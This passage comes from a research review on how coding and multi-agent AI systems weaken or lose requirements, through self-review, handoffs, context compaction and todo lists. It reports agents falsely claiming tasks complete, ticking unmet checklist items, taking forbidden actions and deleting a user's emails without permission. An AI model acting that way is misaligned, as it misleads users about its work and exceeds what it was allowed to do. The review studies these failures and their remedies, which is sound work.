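Wang and Zhang's explanation is that the agent reviews its work with the same assumptions that led to its original choice. In the cattrs task, a list would have included the requirement to preserve structured fields, but an agent that had decided "preserving" means "remaining in the result" could honestly have marked that item as done. The version with ordinary self-review supports this explanation, because it also repeated the full task description but solved only one more task than the unmodified agent.

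Ferraz and colleagues had already found that accurate checking of replies matters more than the quality of the list of requirements. They tested Mistral 7B, a small model, on short writing tasks with several requirements. It met all the requirements in 60.1% of tasks, and this did not change when it wrote its own list and checked its own replies. With a human-verified list, it reached 62.3%. When a program identified the requirements it had missed, it reached 80.4%, so it could repair many replies whose faults it had not detected itself.

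The older methods may also suit coding agents poorly. Ferraz and colleagues filtered code out of their collection of real user requests, *Self-Refine* used tasks ranging from dialogue to mathematics, and *ProgCo* tested its method mainly on instruction-following and mathematics. The methods' weak results on DeepSWE might partly reflect how Wang and Zhang adapted them.

But other studies have also found that current agents are poor judges of finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026), coding agents asked whether an implementation was correct were right 53% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had models estimate the chance that a finished change written by the same model was correct. The reviewing models could read the code but not run it.

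| Model | Average estimate | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Errors in the tasks may explain some of this gap. Kaddour and colleagues used an early version of SWE-bench Pro in which some task descriptions contradicted the tests, so some correct changes may have counted as failures. A later version corrected those descriptions.

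They also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs. In one task, a change that later failed added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer rated the change 85% likely to work. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that the code that builds the response still left the field out, and rated it 25% likely to work.

The new instruction made all three models less overconfident. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for correct and incorrect changes by nearly the same amount, so it did not help the model tell them apart. Gemini and Claude seemed to improve at this, but the differences were not statistically significant.

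Research on simpler tasks has found similar limits. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors came from someone else. Prompting them with a word such as "But" or "However" led them to make some of the missing corrections, so they had the ability but did not use it when continuing an answer in the ordinary way. The adviser role may work for a similar reason, although nobody has tested that directly.

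### From a reported choice to missing behaviour

Wang and Zhang also found that, in the first run of SATISFIX, GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case of specification satisficing in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105.

| Reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | 13 | 23 |
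| All reported cases | 90 | 227 |

These numbers do not measure how often agents weaken requirements in ordinary work. The first message prompts the agent to look for places where it might depart from the text, and a cooperative model may produce some that it would never have acted on. Wang and Zhang also counted reports in which the agent was still undecided. Two AI agents, running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the reports. One of the two researchers checked only the reports on which the agents disagreed, so an error went uncorrected if both agents made it.

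The labels describe what the agent wrote before coding, not whether its final code met the requirement. The test results suggest that the two are only weakly related. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the unmodified agent did slightly better on the 61 tasks that prompted the reported choices, solving 47.1% of them and 40.9% of the other 52. It should have done worse on those 61 if the choices usually led to missing behaviour. Many of the choices may have been harmless, or the tests may not have covered them.

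There is better evidence that reconsidering the choices helps. SATISFIX solved 55.7% of the 61 tasks where GPT-5.6-Luna reported and reconsidered such a choice, a gain of 8.6 points, compared with a gain of 1.4 points on the other 52 tasks. One would expect this difference if the method works by changing those choices, but the SATISFIX figures come from a single run.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SATISFIX helped on tasks with one or two reported cases, but on the 36 tasks with three or more, the agent solved 44.4% with SATISFIX and 54.2% without it. Wang and Zhang suggest that a plan that depends on many such choices is harder to repair all at once. SATISFIX also intervenes only once, so it misses any requirement the agent weakens after coding begins.

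### Weakening is not forgetting

A reminder can help an agent that has forgotten a requirement. In the cattrs run, a reminder would have added no new information, because the agent quoted the requirement in the same reasoning where it set the requirement aside. Researchers can therefore distinguish forgotten requirements from those set aside by reading the trajectory, if the agent writes down its reasoning, but not by looking only at the finished code. Some of the requirements that Zeng and colleagues labelled as misread, or as built only for the main path, could be cases of specification satisficing.

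*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured this difference outside coding. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight fixed requirements, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed them to make the proposal more novel or add another component. After most turns, Kruthof separately asked the models to restate the requirements, and they did so almost perfectly. Yet the share of final proposals that missed at least one requirement despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6.

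These rates depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, they ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the failures Opus found, the proposal had stretched a requirement rather than plainly broken it. But human raters found more violations than the judge did, so an overly strict judge does not fully explain the failures.

Reminding the models of the brief partway through lowered the rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed it for Llama (93.4% to 92.1%). If forgetting were the cause, the reminder should have helped both models.

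The models' own checklists were no more useful. Kruthof had asked the models to include one with the final proposal. He examined 282 cases in which a proposal from one of five commercial models did not fully meet a requirement. The requirement was on the model's checklist in 229 of these cases. The model marked it as met in 223 of those and never flagged it as unmet. The model openly proposed changing the requirement in only two of the 282 cases. Such a checklist would have shown a developer that the model knew the requirements, but not which ones its proposal met.

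Kruthof's models may have prioritized the user's latest message, and the study does not show whether they had considered a choice that met the requirement. It therefore shows that the models knowingly failed to comply, but not that their behavior met the full three-part definition. Kruthof also does not claim that the pattern carries over to code. In a small coding trial, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell short in 19 of 20 answers even without pressure from the user.

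Wang and Zhang's four reasons don't involve the length of the run or a requirement's place in the list. Only one, perceived conflict, depends directly on the number of requirements, because it needs at least two. Perceived conflicts made up 14% of the cases that GPT-5.6-Luna reported and 10% of those that DeepSeek V4 Flash reported. A longer request gives an agent more requirements to weaken, but these figures give little reason to think the agent weakens each one more often. Wang and Zhang did not vary the number of requirements, so this is still untested.

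## Handoffs between agents: requirements lost from orchestrator to subagent

When an orchestrator gives part of the work to a subagent, the subagent often sees only the instructions the orchestrator wrote. If those instructions leave out a requirement, the subagent doesn't know about it and can't check for it, unlike an agent that knowingly weakens a requirement it has read.

In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12–13%. The models that delegated most did not have the largest score gains.

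### Where a requirement can disappear

Suppose an orchestrator receives the renamed-setting request and gives the code to one subagent and the documentation to another. A requirement can go missing at every step:

1. The orchestrator reads the request. If it overlooks the migration note, no subagent will hear about it.
2. It divides up the work. The ban on changing public signatures isn't a piece of work, so it may not end up in anyone's assignment.
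3. It writes a brief for each subagent. "The old name must keep working" may become "keep backward compatibility in mind", which sounds optional.
4. The subagent works from the brief. It can forget or weaken a requirement just as a single agent can.
5. The subagent reports back. It may know that the alias fails in one module but leave this out of a short summary.
6. The orchestrator combines the reports and tells the user that everything is finished. It may disregard a problem that a subagent did report.

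*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these failures in orchestrators that used subagents to look up facts on the web. One orchestrator needed the publication year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but told its subagent to look for a film. Another told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access. The subagent didn't report the problem, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A third rejected a subagent's answer because it contradicted the orchestrator's memory.

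Stojanovska and colleagues summarise an earlier taxonomy, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), as covering failures of specification, coordination between agents, and verification. A requirement lost in a handoff is a coordination failure, but it can look like either of the others. A subagent that changes a public signature seems to have ignored its specification, even if nobody told it that such changes were banned. If the orchestrator then accepts the change, the failure looks like poor verification. Comparing the user's request with the orchestrator's brief shows whether the orchestrator left the requirement out.

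### A requirement recast as advice

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a requirement after an agent has correctly identified it. Their simulated office tasks involve restricted documents, customer-data exports, external sharing, policy exceptions, audit logs and the scope of approvals. Each task has an unmet condition that forbids certain actions. In one, a user wants to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing.

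In each run, a reviewer with the full record identifies the missing approval, a second model call writes the handoff, and an executor chooses an action without seeing the full policy. The main experiment has 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the missing approval in every run, so none of the later failures happened because the reviewer overlooked it.

In the control runs, the handoff stated that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could resolve it and what the executor could do instead. Each of the other runs changed the handoff in one of five ways. Sun and colleagues counted a requirement as deactivated if the handoff no longer expressed it as an active restriction. The table shows the most damaging version of each change.

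| Change to the handoff | Effect on the requirement | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Stated in full | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | Left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | Shortened over several summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | Outweighed by apparent agreement that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
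| Plan assimilation | Treated as an adjustment to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Replaced by approval of a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Deactivation includes both leaving a requirement out of the handoff and mentioning it as though it were optional. Repeated compression mostly removed content. Of these handoffs, 86.1% omitted the statement that the action was blocked, and 88.9% omitted the person or team who could approve it. In the vendor example, the handoff still mentioned the approval, so a search for missing topics would have found nothing wrong, but it described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

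Repeated compression deactivated more requirements than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions, possibly because an executor with incomplete information may still choose a safe option, while one that has read that approval can wait has a reason to go ahead.

The researchers also tried repairing damaged handoffs. Without repairs, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the fact that an approval was missing lowered the rate to 73.4%, while adding only a label saying that the action was blocked lowered it to zero. The executors evidently needed to be told what the missing approval meant they couldn't do.

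These percentages are not estimates for ordinary handoffs, because the researchers designed the changes to put pressure on the requirement. They also instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop for an explicit block but not for a mere caveat. Much of the forbidden action therefore came from the executor following its instructions with a bad handoff. When the researchers asked it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% with the same handoffs. The check prevented most of the immediate harm, but any later agent that relied on the handoff would still have received the weakened requirement.

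Across all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning chose one in 58.3% of runs.

### Restrictions fade faster than facts

A short summary tends to keep the facts that the next agent needs and lose the restrictions on using them. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 36 scenarios from areas such as scheduling, customer support and human resources. The conversations contained restrictions such as "for the coordinator only". A judge model scored how well the handoff preserved each restriction, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). Restrictions averaged about 0.80 in summaries without a length limit and about 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words. Scores for useful facts stayed close to the maximum.

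This is probably because an agent can do its work without knowing the restriction. In the renaming example, a subagent needs the old and new names to make any progress, but it can finish the rename without knowing that public signatures must stay the same.

Facts can also get lost, especially when a subagent reports back. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) studies simulated bank staff who check new customers. Sometimes a customer's name matches that of a politically exposed person, someone whose public role calls for extra checks. If the date of birth and nationality don't match, the bank's policy is not to escalate the case, so the agent that makes the decision needs to know about the mismatch.

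The table shows how often such facts were lost after an agent had found them. It covers cases where the fact had to cross two handoffs in the divided systems.

| System | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Fixed sequence of three agents | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single-agent figures are zero by definition, because a single agent has no handoff in which to lose a fact. The large difference between the two models suggests that the quality of the summaries matters at least as much as the decision to delegate. With Qwen, the subagents found more relevant facts than the single agent did (26 against 16), but only four of those facts reached the orchestrator, even though each subagent was told in its prompt that the orchestrator would receive nothing except its report.

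Losing a fact can make the final decision too lenient or too strict. When the system lost evidence of a hidden owner, it failed to run a required check. When it lost the mismatched birth date and nationality, it escalated a customer who should have been cleared.

The exact loss rates are uncertain because the scoring was based on particular terms in each handoff and may have counted some paraphrases as losses. The agents also did the overall job fully correctly in only 8 of 596 cases.

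### Missing field names in agent-built software

Handoff losses also occur when researchers don't set out to provoke them. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for business tasks such as reviewing invoices and checking documents against policy. In the researchers' own scaffold, an orchestrator interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data, and then writes instructions for a coding subagent, which receives only those instructions.

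The exact names of the input or output fields went missing in about 10% of builds. Other software depends on these names. If a company's system expects a field called `decision` and the new agent returns `result`, the system may be unable to use the answer even if it is correct.

Srivastava and colleagues found that handoff loss was worse for weaker models and did not affect the strongest. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in the divided scaffold and 51.7% in Claude Code, with about the same number of tokens and without an extra optimisation stage. Splitting the work did not visibly hurt its score. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the divided scaffold and 33.3% in Codex. Codex also gave it different tools, so the handoff may explain only a small part of the gap.

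Many requirements never reached the handoff. The simulated user revealed details only when asked, and even Claude Opus 5 drew out just 65% of the requirements, so no brief to a subagent could have included the rest.

### Compaction: a handoff from an agent to itself

A single agent also hands work over during compaction, when a scaffold such as Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. If the scaffold doesn't keep the user's original message, the agent depends on the summary much as a subagent depends on its brief.

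In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects side constraints, which are standing instructions about how to do a task. They based their first experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. An agent running gpt-oss-120b had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and the user told it, "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted the conversation and the user sent a message such as "continue".

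The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those, and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so they provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would.

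Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. A reminder may not correct a summary that misstates the task.

In a larger test, the researchers inserted constraints into long conversations, and the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of them. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of conversation. The researchers had built some of these conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics, which may have made them less coherent than a real session. But even with 126 real constraints from software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

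In conversations with many tool calls, some methods kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens, but fewer as the conversations grew to 100,000. Most methods based on language models kept a constraint more often when it appeared near the end, which is the opposite of the primacy effect in long keyword lists. The researchers think this is because the constraint is then closer to the instruction to summarise, which comes last. A user's original request usually comes first, where it is most likely to be lost.

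Adding "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, raising the best open model's retention of constraints from 24.4% to 38.3% in one comparison. Storing the constraints separately from the summary worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any constraints into a list, which the scaffold added after the summary. The main agent doesn't have to maintain this list, as it would a todo list. This method kept 90–95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The compliance test was a choice between two answers, so 54% was little better than guessing.

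### Typed fields, exact quotations and the original request

A handoff can have typed fields, labelled slots for particular kinds of information. A brief for the renaming task might have one field for the work and another for things that must not change. An empty second field would at least be noticeable. In the office tasks, repeated compression without typed fields deactivated 97.2% of requirements, and the rate of forbidden actions was 31.9%. With a compressed handoff that kept its fields, those figures were 27.8% and zero.

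But a field helps only if its entries are correct. *Facts Without Rules* tested a field listing who was allowed to see each piece of information. With correct entries, the two main models leaked nothing in 48 tests each, but with deliberately wrong entries, leaks occurred in 44 of 48 tests, as often as with no restriction at all. Clear wording also helped without the field. Vague phrases such as "use discretion" led to leaks in 38–73% of cases, depending on the model, while explicit restrictions kept the rate below 15%.

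Quoting each requirement word for word should prevent an orchestrator from turning "must" into "should". Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested this with small requests to choose three settings. One rule required a vendor's network access to be off if a security review was on. Different subagents controlled the two settings, so neither could satisfy the rule alone.

In the quotation method, the orchestrator copied each requirement exactly and translated it into a condition that a program could check. The program discarded quotations that did not appear in the request and tested the final decision against the remaining conditions. If the decision failed, the system could correct it once before stopping without a decision. The table gives the results when nobody interfered with the messages.

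| Model and handoff | All requirements met | Requirement violated | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, typed fields | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotations and checks | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, typed fields | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, quotations and checks | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, typed fields | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
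| Gemma 4 12B, quotations and checks | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, the method prevented many violations but hardly increased the number of completed tasks. The model's first decisions still violated a requirement 64.6% of the time, so the benefit came from the program's check, not the quotations. The other two models already did well with typed fields, and the method made their results worse. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b failed to produce a usable list, three times because of a formatting problem.

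A model can also quote a request exactly but mistake a preference for a requirement. Qwen3-8B did this in 54 of the 139 items that the program accepted. When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list, Qwen3-8B committed no violations and completed 60.4% of the tasks. Each request had only two mandatory requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with 20.

Another remedy is to send the user's original request to every subagent along with its brief. Chen and colleagues cite MasDrift, a study in which anchoring each call to the original request reduced unauthorised actions. Including a message as short as the renaming request would add very little to each brief. It would also preserve requirements that the orchestrator overlooked or softened.

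However, the original request doesn't contain facts that agents discover during the work, such as the customer's mismatched birth date. A subagent may also do work meant for another unless its brief makes the division of work clear. If the brief and the original request conflict, the subagent may follow the brief, as Zeng and colleagues suspected their developer agent did.

For most compound requests, it is probably best to send both documents, tell the subagent that the original takes precedence, and put facts discovered later in separate fields. The orchestrator would still need to check the combined result against the original request. None of these studies tested this combination of measures.

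### When delegation may still pay

Avoiding handoffs can also lead to dropped requirements, because a single agent has to work with a longer context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, asked gpt-oss-20b to solve arithmetic problems and finish with a line in a set format. With a prompt of about 100 tokens, the model always included the line. When unrelated text lengthened the prompt to 63,000 tokens, the model omitted the line from 25.5% of answers, although its arithmetic was no worse. Here, giving each agent a shorter context might have kept the requirement from being dropped.

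Anchan and Sen turn this trade-off into a simple model. They express the chance of failure at each step, ε, as a loss of −log(1−ε), so that losses from successive steps can be added. In the simplest version, the loss grows in proportion to the length of the context. If a fresh agent handles each step, delegation wins when the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the loss from one handoff, s is the length of the handoff summary in tokens, k is the number of tokens each step adds to a single agent's context, and λ is the extra loss per token. The numerator reflects the loss from handing over and reading a summary, and the denominator reflects how quickly a single agent gets worse.

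With the paper's illustrative values (h = 0.02, s = 300, k = 400 and λ = 0.000005), the result is 21.5, so delegation is worthwhile from the 22nd step. If each handoff lost twice as much, delegation would be worthwhile only from the 42nd. If a longer context did no harm, it would never be worthwhile in this model.

The researchers tested the idea on lists of financial transactions. One system used a single agent, and the other started a fresh agent after every five transactions and gave it a short note. The table shows how often each system reached the correct final balance.

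| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The model had predicted that delegation would start to do better at about 10 transactions, but the experiment did not test lists that short. The experiment also made the handoff unusually easy, because the researchers specified what each note had to contain, including the current balance, any amounts on hold and the last 12 transactions. An orchestrator with an ordinary request has to work out what the next agent needs.

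In the web searches that Stojanovska and colleagues studied, requiring delegation gave less accurate results than using a single agent in 21 of 32 comparisons and more accurate results in ten. Most of these requests involved only a few lookups, so a single agent's context had less time to become a problem. Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little.

The formula also treats the losses at each handoff as independent, but if the orchestrator leaves the ban on changing signatures out of its plan, that one mistake can affect every subagent. Delegation is therefore safer for a self-contained job, such as listing every file that uses `timeout`, than for designing the alias, which has to satisfy several requirements at once.

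## Todo lists that the agent keeps for itself

Unlike a subagent, which works from another agent's brief, an agent with a todo list works partly from its own. Early in the run, it turns the request into a list of short items, then ticks them off as it goes. This should help most in long runs, where the request may be far back in the conversation or, after compaction, missing from it. But if the agent overlooks a requirement when it writes the list, it can't recover that requirement from the list later.

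### How the tool works

In Claude Code, the model originally kept its list with a tool called TodoWrite. According to Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, a documentation page from May 2026, each item has a description, a status (pending, in progress or completed) and a label to display while the agent works on it. Every call replaces the whole list. To mark one of ten items as completed, the model has to write out all ten again, and any item it leaves out by mistake is lost from the list.

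Later that month, Anthropic replaced TodoWrite with four tools, one each for adding an item, changing one item, reading one item and reading the whole list. *Claude Code Digest* (2026) explains that rewriting the list wasted tokens and risked losing data when several agents worked together.

The model decides what goes on the list. Anthropic states that Claude creates items for most work with three or more distinct actions and when the user supplies a list of tasks. It may skip the list for short requests.

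OpenAI's Codex has a similar tool called `update_plan`. It takes a list of steps with the same three states, and at most one step may be in progress. In *plan_tool.rs* from agcodex, a modified copy of Codex, the function checks the list's format, sends it to the user's display and returns the words "Plan updated" to the model. According to a comment in the code, the function "doesn't do anything useful" apart from making the model write down a plan that other programs can display. The comment doesn't cover how this affects performance.

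Neither tool compares the list with the request or inspects the work before an item is marked complete, unless a developer adds such a check. Without one, any benefit has to come from the text of the list. Writing the list may make the model go through the request piece by piece, and it puts a short version of the request later in the conversation, closer to the work.

Scaffolds can also show the model its list again. *Lessons from Building Claude Code* (Thariq, 2026), written from inside the Claude Code team at Anthropic, reports that early versions of the agent often forgot what they had to do even with a list, so the team added a reminder every five turns. *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's prompts for compaction and for resuming a long task also refer to the plan. Otherwise the agent might lose its record of progress and repeat completed steps.

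### The renamed setting with one item missing

Suppose the agent receives the renamed-setting request and writes this list:

1. Rename `timeout` to `request_timeout`
2. Keep the old name working as an alias
3. Update the documentation
4. Add tests for the new behaviour
5. Check that public signatures have not changed

The agent has overlooked the migration note. The user's display initially shows five pending items, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't compare it with the request. Each reminder during the work repeats those five items. The developer's message is still in the prompt, but the list is shorter and more recent, so the agent is likely to use the list to decide what to do next.

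If the scaffold then compacts the conversation, it may keep the list but drop the sentence about the migration note. After that, the agent has no way to discover the omission. When it finishes the fifth item, it sees that every item is ticked and reports that all tasks are complete, even though the request also included the migration note.

Without a list, the agent would have had to reread the developer's message to see what was left, and it might have noticed the note. A list can therefore make an early oversight harder to correct. Similarly, Thariq reports that as models improved, the reminders made Claude think it had to stick to the list instead of changing it.

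OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt with a rule called "plan closure". Before finishing, the agent must mark every intention, todo item and plan it has stated as done, blocked or cancelled, and give a reason for any that are blocked or cancelled. This rule should catch an item that the agent wrote down and then forgot. It would not catch the migration note, because the agent never stated an intention to write one.

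The same prompt tells the agent not to commit to tests or broad refactoring unless it will do them now, and otherwise to call them optional next steps and leave them off the plan. This discourages empty promises, but an agent could apply it to tests that the developer explicitly requested. It could then close every item on the plan without having written those tests. In separate prompt guidance, OpenAI tells the model to account for every part of the user's request before it calls the work complete. To follow that instruction, the agent has to check its work against the request, which includes the missing tests.

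### Coarse items and unreliable ticks

An agent can miss part of a request even when its list covers the whole request, because one item can stand for several pieces of work. "Update the documentation" might involve the readme file, the manual page and an example configuration file. If the agent edits only the readme and ticks the item, nothing on the list refers to the other two.

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer's account of working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5, describes telling the agent to remove every regular expression (a pattern for matching text) from a program. The agent left some in place but reported that it had removed them all. On a todo list, this job would probably be one item to tick off, however many expressions the program contained. The programmer also found that when given 100 pairs of files to compare, Claude Code inspected one or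 two carefully and then wrote a script for the rest. Giving it five pairs per conversation worked better.

The forgotten billing check in Anthropic's three-day session also shows the danger of coarse todo items. The agent could have correctly ticked off an item that read "run a live scan" once the scan finished, without having looked at the billing output.

Finer todo items help only if the agent knows what the items should be. An agent asked to rename some badly named fields can't list the 62 files involved until it has searched for them. It has to add items as it finds more work, and it may not do so if it treats its first list as fixed.

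Prohibitions are also awkward because the agent can violate them after ticking them off. For example, it can check the public signatures, tick item 5 and then change a signature while repairing a failing test, leaving the item wrongly ticked. The agent needs to check such items last or reopen them after every edit.

A tick records what the agent believed at the time. In Kruthof's study, for example, the models ticked almost every listed requirement that their proposals did not fully meet. Airline checklists can require the crew to state the observed flap setting instead of saying "set", and a todo item could likewise require the agent to give the location of the migration note. Claude Code's newer tools accept extra data with each item, so a developer could tell the agent to record such evidence there, though someone would still have to check it.

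### Anthropic's feature file

The best-known attempt to make an agent's list more reliable is Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025). ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) It deals with projects too large for one context window, which the agent works on over a series of sessions. The agent starts each session with no memory of the last, which Anthropic compares to software engineers working in shifts without knowing what happened on the previous one.

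*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes several ways agents tended to fail. They tried to build the whole application at once. In later sessions, they sometimes saw that much of it already worked and declared the project finished. They also marked features as complete after narrow tests, without trying them in the running application.

Anthropic's remedy begins with a separate "initializer" session, which writes no features. It creates a progress log, a version-control repository, a file listing the application's features, and a script that starts the application. The feature file for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. Each entry has a category, a description such as "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", the steps for testing it, and a `passes` field that starts as false.

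Each later session follows a routine:

1. Read the progress log and the version history.
2. Choose one feature that does not yet pass.
3. Build it and test it in a browser, as a user would.
4. Change its `passes` field to true if the test succeeds.
5. Save the code and update the log.

The agent may change only the `passes` field. This rule bars it from reaching a full set of passes by deleting hard features or editing their descriptions to make them easier. Anthropic stored the file as JSON because its models were less likely to make inappropriate changes to JSON than to Markdown.

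This fixes several weaknesses of an ordinary todo list. The file is stored outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove it. An agent that finds 60 passing entries out of 200 can tell that the project is unfinished. Each entry also specifies a test, so the agent should rely on more than its memory of having written some code when it changes `passes`. SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents*, a listing of a later Anthropic code repository, calls a related rule a "default-FAIL contract", under which a task counts as unfinished until there is observable evidence that it works.

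The file can still be incomplete. The initializer expands a request of a sentence or so into hundreds of requirements, and it may omit some. The editing rule keeps later sessions from reducing their work by changing the list, but taken literally, it also keeps them from adding missing features or correcting the initializer's other mistakes. The agent that built a feature also still decides whether it passes.

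Anthropic reported its engineers' observations but published no comparison of runs with and without the feature file. The engineers used the file together with the progress log, the version history, the browser tests and the rule of working on one feature at a time, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the file.

### What Anthropic later removed

In 2026, Anthropic described a revised version in which a planner agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator agent built the application in "sprints", one feature at a time, and an evaluator agent tested the running application after each sprint.

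Before a sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on a "contract" that stated what the generator would build and how the evaluator would verify it. These contracts were much more detailed than a typical todo list. In a project to build a video game maker, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The generator also no longer ticked off its own items.

Anthropic compared this system with a single agent on the game maker, with both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent produced editors that looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game with some faults, and cost over 20 times as much. Anthropic ran each system only once, and the full system's planner had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the two had different requirements.

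In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer repeatedly read its logs and revised its prompt until its judgements were reasonable. Even then, it missed bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer began removing parts one at a time, starting with the sprints. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The newer model apparently no longer needed a list to divide its work into steps, but it still built less without a written description of what to build. These are one engineer's impressions, not a controlled test, but they suggest that a list of steps and a list of requirements can have quite different value,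 even though both look like todo lists.

The evaluator also stayed, but moved to the end of the build. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the agents built a music production program. The evaluator praised it as a strong application but pointed out that several main features appeared on screen without working. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, for example, although the specification called for this. After another round, the audio recording button switched on and off but captured no sound. An agent could easily have ticked off an item called "audio recording" because of that button.

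Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it approached its perceived context limit. Anthropic responded by clearing the context and starting a fresh agent with a written handoff. This behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the later system let one session run throughout. This earlier cause of premature completion was unrelated to todo lists, and an agent that stops for this reason may still be tracking the pending items correctly.

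### Controlled evidence from scratchpads

The closest controlled experiment tested tools that resemble a todo list. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, August 2026) compared six sets of tools for fixing bugs. Three models (Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) tried to fix each of 65 reported bugs ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs. The basic set gave the agent only a command line.

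One version added a scratchpad, which accepted any text and returned a confirmation. Another added a tool that recorded hypotheses about the bug, each with a confidence level and a status, and returned the hypotheses recorded so far. The agent could have written the same things in its ordinary reasoning. Both tools had little effect, and Xu and colleagues conclude that such tools rarely change how a model reasons.

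The experiment did detect effects of other tools. Adding separate tools for common jobs such as searching, viewing and editing files made the agents more consistent. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the measure of success in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. But the share of bugs fixed stayed about the same across all six sets of tools.

These results are a reason to doubt that storing text helps by itself, but they are weaker evidence about todo lists for compound requests. Neither tool kept a list of requirements or reminded the agent of unfinished items. A bug report usually asks for one main result, so a list would have little to track. Xu and colleagues also scored fixes with hidden tests and did not count dropped requirements.

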